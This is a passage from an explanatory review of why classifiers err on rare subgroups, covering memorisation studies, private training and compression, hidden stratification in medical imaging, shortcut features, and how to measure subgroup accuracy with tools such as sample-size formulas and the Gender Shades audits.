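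Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class. In each pair, the training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and training on it had to raise the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in those pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such partner |
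|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |

Low numbers are expected for MNIST, which has many examples of each digit and little variety among them. With so many possible pairs, some could pass the threshold by luck. To check this, Feldman and Zhang ran the search twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 networks each time. They found 1,095 pairs in one search and 1,062 in the other, and about 82% of each set also appeared in the other.

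They also removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs at once. Accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs fell from 72% to 45%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Those 888 images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so the removed images had mainly helped the model classify the test images they were paired with.

The test images stayed the same and only the training set changed, so the new errors must have come from the missing training images. This is better evidence than a comparison between common and rare groups, which may differ in difficulty as well as in size.

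Some of the pairs, however, make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is, because they exist only as an accident of how people collected the datasets. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series. A test image that appears to depend on only one training image may also depend on others whose influence falls just below the threshold.

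The pairs involve only a small share of ImageNet's test images, so they cannot account for most of a network's errors. But the method also misses part of the effect of rarity, because a test image cannot be paired if its subgroup has no training examples. In a training set of n images, subgroups with a frequency of 1/n are about as likely to have no examples as to have one.

Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorisation takes place. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, kept its embedding and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorisation was therefore in the embedding, where a memorised image lies close to others of its class. Embeddings are thus harder to use for measuring atypicality, since an unusual training image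 may no longer look unusual there.

### Disputes about memorisation

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, found no widely adopted definition of memorisation. Many papers use the word to mean simply fitting the training data, while others use it for a privacy problem, in which a model reveals a phone number or some other detail unrelated to its task.

Conclusions about memorisation depend on how it is defined. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures it by how accurately a network can predict random labels attached to the training images. On CIFAR-100, this measure did not correlate with Feldman and Zhang's scores. The paper concludes that those scores measure generalisation instead, and that reducing memorisation and improving generalisation are not directly linked. This is a fair objection to broad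 claims that memorisation is good for networks. The finding about rare examples still holds, because removing the images caused errors whether their effect is called memorisation or generalisation.

An older objection comes from Arpit and colleagues (2017), who studied regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training set too closely. They showed that it can make a network worse at fitting random labels without much loss of test accuracy on real ones, and explained this by arguing that learning does not require memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly, while test accuracy was at most 78%, so by Feldman's definition they were still memorising. Test accuracy clearly fell along with the ability to fit random labels only for the two techniques that stopped short of a perfect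 fit.

### What a classifier needs in order to use rare examples

A classifier trained on examples of a rare subgroup can still misclassify that subgroup if it is too simple to treat it separately from the rest of its class. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with film reviews. Most negative reviews contain more negative phrases than positive ones, but a few praise the film until a negative verdict at the end. If each review's score is its number of positive phrases minus its number of negative phrases, ordinary negative reviews score lowest, positive reviews fall in the middle and the unusual negative reviews score highest, so no single cutoff can separate negative reviews from positive ones.

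In their mathematical version, each of these three clusters is a Gaussian. The two classes are equally common, and a share p of the negative class is ordinary. A linear classifier can only divide the line at one point, so it classifies the unusual negative reviews as positive. Its error stays near (1 − p)/2 no matter how far apart the clusters are or how many examples it has. If 10% of negative reviews are unusual, the error is about 5%. A classifier with a separate Gaussian for the unusual reviews can bring its error close to zero.

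This result supports only part of Feldman's theory, although Bolatov and colleagues present it as confirmation. Their better classifier is given the number of clusters and the frequency of each in advance, information that Feldman's algorithm has no way to obtain. The result does show that a rare subgroup can need extra flexibility in the model, though deep networks usually have plenty of it.

A classifier can also get a rare input right if it has learned the input's parts separately. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a linear model that predicts a number by adding up the contributions of the features present. Common features appear often enough for the model to learn their contributions precisely. If a training example contains these and one rare feature, subtracting the known contributions leaves the contribution of the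 rare one. The model can therefore learn a rare feature's contribution from a single example, and can then predict correctly when two rare features occur together, even if no training example contained both.

To test whether neural networks can learn from a single example, Zhou and colleagues trained them to add three handwritten digits. The training set also included ten unfamiliar characters, each standing for a number and appearing exactly once. The test inputs combined two of these characters, which never happened in training. A network that processed the three pictures separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, prevented memorisation and raised this loss to 2.87. A network that mixed the three pictures together from its first layer had a loss of about 23 with or without strong weight decay.

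So a combination can be easier than one would expect from its number of training examples, provided the network's design suits the task. The experiment was an easy test, though, because the test inputs reused the same pictures of the unfamiliar characters, and the network never had to recognise a new drawing of one. Zhou and colleagues also point out that memorising a rare feature can be harmful when it has the wrong label or appears with another feature only by coincidence.

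### Private training and compression

If predictions for rare subgroups depend on memorisation, limiting memorisation should increase error more for them than for common subgroups. Feldman calculates the effect for ten classes, 5,000 subgroups with Zipf frequencies and an algorithm whose memorisation of any example cannot exceed 0.5. The limit adds about 1.5 percentage points to the error with 50,000 training examples and 3.5 with 10,000. If one dataset combines a population with 50,000 examples and another with 10,000, the same limit adds more than twice as much error for the smaller population.

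Differential privacy deliberately limits how much any one training example can affect a model. It guarantees that changing one entry in the training data will multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, so a small ε means strong privacy. The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps how far any one example can move the parameters in a single step and then adds random noise. This hinders learning most when a rare subgroup has only one example, because no similar examples push the parameters in the same direction.

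By 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov had found in experiments, which Feldman cites, that private training reduced accuracy more for less well represented subgroups, as predicted. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) have since tested this pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*. They ranked test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class and treated the highest-ranked as rare. Private training gave clearly lower accuracy on these images than on the rest, while accuracy without it was nearly the same across the ranking.

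Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, but it is weaker than their experiments. They derive upper bounds on the error for a simple two-layer network, and the bound for rare inputs grows faster with the added noise, but a higher upper bound does not prove a higher error. Their experiments also used ε = 8, at which the guarantee allows a probability to change by a factor of almost 3,000 and so hardly rules out memorisation. The damage to unusual images more likely came from the capping and the noise than from the formal guarantee.

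The evidence on compression is more mixed. Developers compress a network so that it needs fewer computing resources to run, either by removing some of its parameters (pruning) or by storing them less precisely (quantisation). *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) sums up the findings for images. Hooker and colleagues (2020) found that a compressed network could keep almost the same overall accuracy but make many more errors on a small set of under-represented examples. Tran and colleagues (2023) found that moderate pruning need not widen the gaps between groups, but that gaps emerged when they removed a large share of the parameters.

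Speech recognition shows a similar pattern, with exceptions. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) measures how many seconds people need to correct each minute of transcribed speech. Pruning half the parameters of a large model more than doubled the gap in correction time between Black speakers, the worst-served group, and Asian speakers, the best-served. In four tests with mid-sized models, however, quantisation harmed the best-served accent proportionally more. The worst-served group is not necessarily the rarest in the training data, so these results are only indirect evidence about rarity.

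A recent study of language models goes against the prediction. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on well-known and obscure facts. The models were always more accurate on the well-known facts, except when compression had ruined a model completely. But compression destroyed a larger share of their knowledge of well-known facts than of obscure ones. After pruning of 5% of its layers, one model got wrong 19% of the obscure questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 38 to 40% of the better-known ones.

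The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. Recalling facts is also a different task from classifying inputs, and the comparison includes only obscure facts that the original model answered correctly, which may be ones it had learned unusually well or could easily guess. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that compression always hurts rare cases most. The evidence that rare cases suffer most is considerably stronger for private training of image classifiers.

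## Causes of subgroup error other than rarity

A classifier may do badly on a rare subgroup for reasons unrelated to the number of training examples. Photographs of the subgroup may not contain enough information to separate the classes, or many of the training labels may be wrong. Collecting more examples helps with only some causes of error, so developers need to know which cause is responsible.

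### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues split a group's error into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a new random training set of the same size. For any photograph, the main prediction is the class that most of these networks choose. The optimal prediction is the class that is most often correct for photographs with exactly that appearance. Then

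noise = how often the optimal prediction is wrong

bias = 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one, otherwise 0

variance = the share of networks that disagree with the main prediction

and for the group as a whole

expected error = average noise + average bias + average variance

These are weighted averages. For instance, variance has a minus sign where the main prediction is not optimal, because with two classes a network that disagrees with the majority makes the better prediction.

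Suppose one in ten lesions with a certain appearance is a melanoma. The optimal prediction is "harmless" and the noise is 0.10. If 80% of the networks predict "harmless", the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.20. The expected error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.26. Variance contributes 0.20 of this, and noise contributes 0.06 after weighting. If more training data brought every network to the optimal prediction, the error would still be 0.10.

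More data can be expected to reduce the variance part of the error. One group may have higher variance than another because it has fewer examples or because its members differ more among themselves. Chen and colleagues attribute unequal bias to a model that is not flexible enough to fit both groups, like the single cutoff that could not handle the unusual film reviews. But having too few examples can also cause bias. If 70% of networks trained on 10,000 photographs classify a certain unpigmented melanoma as harmless when the optimal prediction is melanoma, this counts as bias under the definition, even though training on ten times as many photographs might correct it.

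Noise depends on what the photographs show, not on the network, so more training examples don't reduce it. Suppose the best possible classifier, which has no bias or variance, is wrong for 2% of pigmented lesions and 15% of unpigmented ones. A designer could narrow that gap only by making the classifier worse on pigmented lesions or by giving it new information, such as how fast the lesion has grown. Chen and colleagues prove that the same holds for any two groups with unequal noise.

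Researchers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data. Bias and noise are much harder to estimate for images, so most of the evidence on causes comes from comparing subgroups or changing the training data.

### The hidden stratification study

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined three X-ray datasets for hidden stratification, in which a labelled class contains subgroups on which a network does worse. They expected worse performance on subgroups that were rare, had unreliable labels, had subtle visible signs, or lacked a feature that usually went with the label.

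| Images | Subgroup | Share of positive cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures | Pertrochanteric | 50% | Sensitivity 0.997 |
| | Subcapital | 26% | Sensitivity 0.987 |
| | Cervical | 13% | Sensitivity 0.911 |
| | Subtrochanteric | 5% | Sensitivity 0.957 |
| | Subtle (any location) | 6% | Sensitivity 0.900 |
| Abnormal bones and joints | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUROC 0.76 |
| | Metal hardware | 11% | AUROC 0.98 |
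| Collapsed lungs | With a chest drain | 80% | AUROC 0.94 |
| | Without a chest drain | 20% | AUROC 0.77 |

The hip network had a sensitivity of 0.981 over all 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was significantly lower on cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thighbone, and on subtle ones. Subtrochanteric fractures were the rarest type listed, yet the network's sensitivity on them was not significantly below the overall figure. This is weak evidence against an effect of rarity, because there were only 29 such fractures and each miss lowers the sensitivity by more than three percentage points. The cervical result is also hard to interpret because a fracture can be both cervical and subtle, so some of the loss may come from faint fracture lines rather than scarcity.

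The bone and joint X-rays are a clearer example. The network had to separate normal images from abnormal ones, and its overall AUROC was 0.91. Implanted metal was the smallest of the three listed subgroups, but the network did best on it, presumably because metal is brighter than anything else in an X-ray. Degenerative joint disease was the largest subgroup and had a much lower score. Its signs are subtle, and of the images in which a radiologist later found it, only 60% had originally been labelled abnormal. Adding more images labelled in the same way would add more of these labelling errors.

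Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested how well an existing network detected collapsed lungs in CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time in patients with drains and 60% of the time in those without. Patients without drains matter more to a hospital because an untreated collapse can kill, while patients with drains are already being treated.

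These comparisons do not show how much each cause contributes, because the subgroups differ in several ways at once. The same study therefore included a more controlled test on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images for each of its 100 kinds of object, grouped into 20 broad classes of five kinds each. A network trained only on the broad labels was still more than 30 percentage points less accurate on some kinds than on their broad class as a whole. To check whether these differences were due to chance, the researchers shuffled the kind labels among the images within each broad class, and the variance in accuracy between kinds fell by 66% on average.

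They then removed 75% of the dolphins from the training set. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell from 69% to 65%. Removing the same share of mountains lowered accuracy on mountains by 19 points. Removing training images does not make dolphins inherently harder to recognise, so the drop came from having fewer examples. Wrong labels also lowered accuracy. Giving a quarter of the mountains a random wrong label reduced accuracy on mountains by 17 points, almost as much as removing three quarters of them. For dolphins the drop was only five points, which could be chance with about 100 test images of each kind.

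Rarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a classifier to perform poorly on a subgroup. The classifier performed poorly on degenerative joint disease, which was common, and very well on metal hardware, which was uncommon. Making a subgroup rarer can still worsen the classifier's performance on it.

### Changing a subgroup's share while difficulty stays fixed

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, asked why having a smaller share of the training data harms some subgroups but not others. They took networks already trained for a task on a random sample of the data and retrained them on sets of constant size, in which a subgroup's share varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points.

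In one controlled experiment, researchers trained a network to decide whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. The digits were red or green, and the researchers divided them either by colour or into low and high digits. The subgroups had the same proportion of even digits, the same starting accuracy and the same share of the first training set. When the share of either colour fell, accuracy on that colour hardly changed, but when the share of low or high digits fell, accuracy on those digits dropped sharply.

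Their explanation is that a subgroup needs examples of its own when the network must use different features to recognise it. A red 4 and a green 4 have the same shape, so either one teaches the network about the other. A 4 and an 8 are both even but look different. Alloula and colleagues measure this by how far apart two subgroups of the same class lie in the embedding. Their measure is the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. They prove that, for a fixed embedding,

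change in a subgroup's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If the distance ε between two subgroups is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing their shares of the training data can move a subgroup's accuracy by at most two percentage points. The measured distance between low and high digits was 0.17, which allows a change of 34 points, so the bound is of little use for subgroups that lie well apart. In experiments on skin images, chest X-rays and online comments, accuracy was generally more sensitive to a subgroup's share when the subgroups lay further apart. A chest X-ray network did equally well on older patients whether or not its retraining set included any. A skin network was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its retraining set had none from that source.

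The networks' initial training included every subgroup, so a subgroup with a 0% share in retraining was not new to them. However, networks trained from scratch showed the same pattern, with larger effects. The subgroups were also broad, such as men and women, so the results may not hold for a subgroup with only a handful of members.

Some accuracy gaps between subgroups persist regardless of each subgroup's share of the training data. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained chest X-ray networks on sets with 0%, 50% and 100% women. On the NIH dataset, from which CXR-14 comes, the networks detected collapsed lungs better in men even when all the training images were of women. Breast tissue seems unlikely to explain this, because the networks did better on women in CheXpert, another large public dataset, and cropping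 out the lower two fifths of each image did not close the gaps. Networks trained on either dataset showed a large gap between the sexes only when the test images came from NIH, so something about that dataset, perhaps label errors, must account for much of the difference.

A subgroup's accuracy also depends on how many of its members have the disease. If a classifier correctly identifies 60% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones, its accuracy is 91.5% in a subgroup where one patient in ten is sick and 77.5% where half are. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), an automatic search found subgroups whose accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 and whose share of sick patients ranged from 8% to 61%. AUROC does not depend on that share, but it still ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, so the mix of sick and healthy patients explains only part of the difference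 in accuracy.

### The chest drain as a shortcut feature

A chest drain is a shortcut feature, one that appears with the label in most training examples but is not what the label means. In CXR-14, most patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, which is much easier to see than the lung's thin edge. A network that responds to the drain therefore gets most of the positive cases right, and training reinforces this response because it lowers the average loss.

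Using a chest drain as a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung raises a network's score even on a held-out test from the same hospitals. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that relying on such a feature can improve predictions on new inputs from the training distribution. But the shortcut gives the wrong answer for patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, and for patients with a drain and no collapsed lung. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks did worse on both groups, in the NIH data and in CheXpert.

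Shortcuts and rarity are linked, since a feature stops being useful as a shortcut if too many examples contradict it. But the contradicting examples need not be very rare. In the CXR-14 test, for example, a fifth of the collapsed lungs had no drain. The shortcut may not explain the whole difference between 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, because the cases without drains are probably also harder to classify. Small untreated collapses are so faint that radiologists often miss them.

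A later study, *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021), found no such gap in Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained to report 124 findings, including chest drains. On 2,557 X-ray studies, its AUROC for an ordinary collapsed lung was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for patients without a drain. The researchers had decided in advance that a loss of more than 0.05 would matter clinically. They could rule out a loss of that size in all four subgroups they tested, both for ordinary collapses and for the more dangerous kind that pushes the heart and windpipe aside. The largest loss, 0.013, was for patients who were not upright, the only one of the four subgroups without its own training label.

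Annalise.ai, which sells the product, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. One of the other two was Oakden-Rayner, who had led the hidden stratification study. The result shows that a network can detect collapsed lungs well without relying on a drain, but not whether the detailed labels were the reason, because the researchers did not train a second network without them for comparison. The test images also came from the same population as the training images, and the subgroups did not include patients with a drain but no collapsed lung, in whom false alarms caused by the drain would appear.

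### Larger models and minority groups

Making a network larger can increase its error on minority groups, even though a larger network has room to learn the real signs of a class as well as the shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, when they gave minority groups extra weight in training. One task was to tell blond hair from other hair in celebrity portraits, where blond men are rare. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst-served group in new portraits. Networks large enough to fit every training example misclassified more than 60% of it, although their average error was lower. The second task was to separate waterbirds from landbirds in a dataset where waterbirds usually appear against water, which makes the background a shortcut. The worst-group error in that task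 rose from 26.6% to at least 42.4%.

They explain this with a simple model in which each example has three kinds of feature:

core feature = label + a large random error

shortcut feature = usually the label, in the minority groups its opposite, + a small random error

noise features = many random numbers, different for every example

The label is +1 or −1. The noise features contain no information about it, but a classifier can use them to memorise individual examples. It gives weight to one example's pattern of random numbers, which corrects that example's score and hardly affects any other.

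A classifier with enough noise features can fit the training set by relying on either the shortcut or the core feature and memorising the examples that feature gets wrong. In a training set of 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the minority groups, a classifier that relies on the shortcut has to memorise the 300 minority examples. If the random error in the core feature has a standard deviation of 1, that feature points the wrong way for about 16% of all examples, so a classifier that relies on it has to memorise about 480. Training favours the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorised example makes the weights larger, so the classifier relies on the shortcut. With 600 minority examples, it would rely on the core feature instead. This count is a simplification, since the proof also requires every training example to be right by a certain margin.

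A small classifier cannot memorise examples, and the shortcut would misclassify the minority ones, which carry extra weight in training, so it has to rely on the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the majority makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples and the shortcut is precise enough, a large classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while one without noise features can get less than a quarter wrong. In simulations with a less extreme majority of 90%, the worst-group error still rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for large ones. It did not rise with size when the groups were equally large or when the researchers removed the shortcut.

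These results seem to contradict Feldman's claim that memorising rare examples improves accuracy on their subgroups, but the two models differ in what the classifier uses to memorise. In Feldman's model, a memorised example resembles the rest of its subgroup, so memorising it improves predictions for them too. The classifier in Sagawa and colleagues' model memorises each example using random numbers that no other example shares, which does not help the rest of the subgroup. A real network could memorise in either way, and a perfect fit to the training set is compatible with both.

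The finding does not mean that larger networks are generally worse for minority groups. Under ordinary training, without the extra weight, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training across several kinds of image and language network and found that greater size never hurt the worst group. It helped on two of their datasets when the networks had already been trained on other data. On the bird pictures, a 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one.

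The length of training also affects subgroup error. In experiments on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) found that accuracy on the minority lagged at first but later caught up, on both training and test images. Developers who stop training as soon as average accuracy looks good may therefore leave a gap that longer training would have narrowed.

### Noise in the inputs

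Two groups can also end up with different errors when neither has worse data than the other. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show this for linear regression, which predicts a number by fitting a straight line. In their example the aim is to predict a quantity z from a measurement x, where x is z plus a random error with variance 1. Two thirds of the population belong to a group in which z has mean 1 and variance 0.5. In the other third, z has mean 4 and variance 1. With unlimited data, the best line is

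prediction = 0.55 + 0.73x

The slope is below 1 because an extreme measurement is probably extreme partly because of error, so the best line pulls every prediction towards the overall mean of 2. The smaller group lies further from that mean, so the line underestimates its values by 0.55 on average, while it overestimates the larger group's by 0.27. The average squared error is 0.90 for the smaller group and 0.64 for the larger.

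Adding a variable for group membership stops a model from overestimating or underestimating a group on average, but two people with the same true value then get different predictions if they belong to different groups. Khani and Liang also found that adding noise to real data widened the gap between groups in school grades and crime rates, where the groups had different distributions, but not in law students' grades, where the distributions were similar.

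A related effect applies to deep classifiers, although they do not fit straight lines, because the best guess from an unclear input depends on what is common. In the imaginary skin clinic, 10% of lesions are harmless pink spots and 0.5% are unpigmented melanomas. Suppose a blurred photograph could equally well show either of these, and could not show anything else. The chance that it shows a melanoma is then 0.5/10.5, or about 5%, so "harmless" is the prediction most likely to be right. A classifier that always makes the most likely prediction misses every unpigmented melanoma photographed that way, even if it has trained on millions of them. Training on more photographs in the same proportions would not help, though sharper ones might.

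## How average scores hide weak subgroups, and what it takes to measure them

Whether the errors on a rare subgroup come from scarcity, noise or a shortcut, they barely change the overall accuracy. If every input belongs to exactly one subgroup, then

overall accuracy = Σᵢ wᵢ × (accuracy on subgroup i)

where wᵢ is subgroup i's share of the inputs. Suppose a classifier is right on 96% of the common inputs, which make up 99% of the total, and on 60% of a rare subgroup that makes up the other 1%. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 96% + 0.01 × 60%, or 95.6%. If it did as well on the rare subgroup as on the rest, the figure would be 96%, and few people would investigate a difference of 0.4 points.

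A low overall error rate limits how badly a classifier can do on large subgroups. Even if all the errors fell in one subgroup, the error rate there could be no higher than the overall error rate divided by the subgroup's share of the inputs. With an overall error rate of 4.4%, accuracy must be at least 91% on any subgroup that contains half the inputs, and at least 56% on any that contains a tenth. A subgroup with less than 4.4% of the inputs has no guaranteed minimum accuracy, because the classifier could be wrong on every input in it.

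Developers who choose between classifiers by average accuracy can make predictions worse for a rare subgroup. Suppose a new version gets 96.5% of the common inputs right but only 20% of the rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 95.7%, a tenth of a percentage point higher than the old version's.

If the rare subgroup grows to 20% of the cases in use, the old version's overall accuracy falls to 88.8%, even though its accuracy on each group is unchanged. The fall equals the change in the subgroup's share multiplied by the accuracy gap, 0.19 × 36, or 6.8 percentage points.

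Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes a 2025 study in which MIT researchers looked for hidden failures of this kind. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting, such as a hospital, then searched data from a second setting for examples on which the most accurate models did badly. The model with the best average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. For instance, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. Because the search picks out examples that the best models get wrong, these percentages show how much an average can hide, but not how often the model with the best average would be the worst on a subgroup chosen in advance.

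### How many test cases a rare subgroup needs

The obvious remedy is to measure accuracy on the rare subgroup separately, but a test set may contain too few of its members. If the true accuracy on a subgroup is a, and the test set has n cases from it, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

Only cases from the subgroup count towards n. For the classifier above, random test sets of different sizes give these margins:

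| Test cases | Expected rare cases | Margin on overall accuracy (95.6%) | Margin on rare subgroup (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.3 points | 30 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.4 points | 10 points |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 points | 3 points |

The formula is itself unreliable with as few as ten cases. If the classifier gets six of the ten right, a better method, the Wilson interval, puts the true accuracy between 31% and 83%. The number of rare cases also varies by chance, and about one in 15 random test sets of 1,000 will have five or fewer. ADAE's result on unpigmented melanomas is similarly uncertain, because detecting three out of eight is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 14% to 69%.

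To plan a test, one can solve the formula for n:

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / margin²

For a margin of 5 points at 60% accuracy, n is 369. If the accuracy is unknown, 50% is the safe assumption because it gives the largest n, 385. A random test set would need about 36,900 cases to contain 369 from a subgroup with a 1% share. If the imaginary skin clinic photographed 10,000 lesions a year, 0.5% of them unpigmented melanomas, it would need more than seven years to collect 369 of these melanomas.

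Testers can avoid most of this work by oversampling, which means including rare cases more often than a random draw would. In a test set of 1,000, using 400 rare and 600 common cases cuts the margin of error for the rare subgroup from 30 points to 5, while the margin for overall accuracy only grows from 1.3 points to 1.6. However, the testers must then calculate overall accuracy by weighting the two groups by their true shares, 99% and 1%. If they simply count correct answers, they will get 81.6%, which is the accuracy for a population where 40% of cases are rare ones.

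Oversampling also requires knowing which cases belong to the subgroup, and the extra cases must be representative of it. Unpigmented melanomas from a specialist hospital are probably harder to classify than those at an ordinary clinic, because doctors refer the doubtful ones.

Testing many subgroups raises the risk of false alarms. When there is no real difference, a standard significance test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 subgroups, each test then needs about 76% more cases to keep the same 90% chance of detecting a real difference. This is difficult for rare subgroups, which already have few cases. It is often more practical to use the first round to identify subgroups that may differ,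 then test those again on fresh data.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a subgroup is fine because its accuracy is not significantly lower. With ten cases, almost no difference in accuracy is statistically significant. Testers can avoid this mistake by deciding beforehand how large a loss in accuracy they need to rule out, as Seah and colleagues did.

### Gender Shades and later audits

*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) is the best-known subgroup audit of commercial classifiers. In *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026) credit it with first showing why audits should look at combinations of attributes, such as sex and skin tone. Buolamwini and Gebru used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the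 Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female.

No product had an error rate above 0.8% on lighter-skinned men, but the highest error rate on darker-skinned women was 34.7%. Microsoft's product was wrong on 10.7% of women, 12.9% of darker-skinned people and 20.8% of darker-skinned women, so measuring errors by gender or skin tone alone would have hidden how high the error rate was for darker-skinned women.

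The classifier's overall error rate was 6.3%. Darker-skinned women made up about 21% of the faces and about 70% of the errors. If they had been only 2% of the faces, and the other groups had kept their relative proportions, the overall error rate would have been 2.8%. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the countries the faces came from to get a good balance of skin tones and sexes, which is a form of oversampling.

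The audit could not show whether these faces were in distribution for the products, because the companies had not published their training data. Darker-skinned women may have been a rare subgroup in that data or missing from it. The official portraits may also have differed from the training photographs in other ways. *Gender Shades* is therefore good evidence that an average can hide a serious failure, but it only weakly supports any conclusion about the cause.

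In 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies in the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in that audit, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on the same group. Public criticism probably prompted the improvements. But the companies knew how the first audit had tested them, so the gains on those 1,270 faces may overstate the gains on other faces.

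In the same year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. Many algorithms had high rates of false matches for East Asian faces, but several from Chinese developers did not. One would expect this pattern if the make-up of the training data mattered, although the institute did not test for causes.

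### Ways of reporting performance beyond the average

Accuracy per named subgroup, the measure in *Gender Shades*, is the easiest to understand and act on. A dermatologist can see how often the classifier is right about lesions under a nail. But someone must first think of the subgroup and label its members, and finding weak subgroups that nobody has labelled requires a separate search. Combining attributes also leaves few cases in each subgroup. Four attributes with five values each produce 625 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 has an average of 16 cases for each.

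People often want to boil a table of subgroup accuracies down to one figure for the gap, and the choice of figure matters more than one might expect. The usual options are the difference between two groups' error rates and their ratio. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose a third, the number of test cases needed to detect the gap. The fewer cases this takes, the more biased the classifier. For two groups with error rates ε₁ and ε₂, they use a standard approximation:

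N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂)]²

Here N is the number of cases from each group, and z_α and z_β are constants that depend on how many false alarms and missed differences the tester will accept. Changing the constants multiplies every N by the same factor, so it does not affect which of two classifiers counts as more biased.

A gap of 10 points has an N of 319 if the error rates are 20% and 30%, but only 42 if they are 0% and 10%. The difference in N seems reasonable, since a group that suffers all of the errors is relatively worse off than one that suffers somewhat more than half. The ratio of the error rates can exaggerate bias when both rates are near zero. Rates of 0.01% and 0.03% have a ratio of 3, although errors are very rare in both groups. N becomes very large in such cases, which correctly indicates little bias.

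Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared the three measures on face-recognition results that Wu and Bowyer published in 2023. For Asian faces, the five algorithms scored as follows:

| Algorithm | Women recognised | Men recognised | Difference in error | Ratio of errors | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 79.8% | 14.8 points | 1.73 | 154 |
| 2 | 81.6% | 94.4% | 12.9 points | 3.32 | 101 |
| 3 | 81.6% | 93.1% | 11.6 points | 2.68 | 135 |
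| 4 | 81.2% | 93.0% | 11.8 points | 2.68 | 131 |
| 5 | 90.0% | 96.8% | 6.8 points | 3.11 | 214 |

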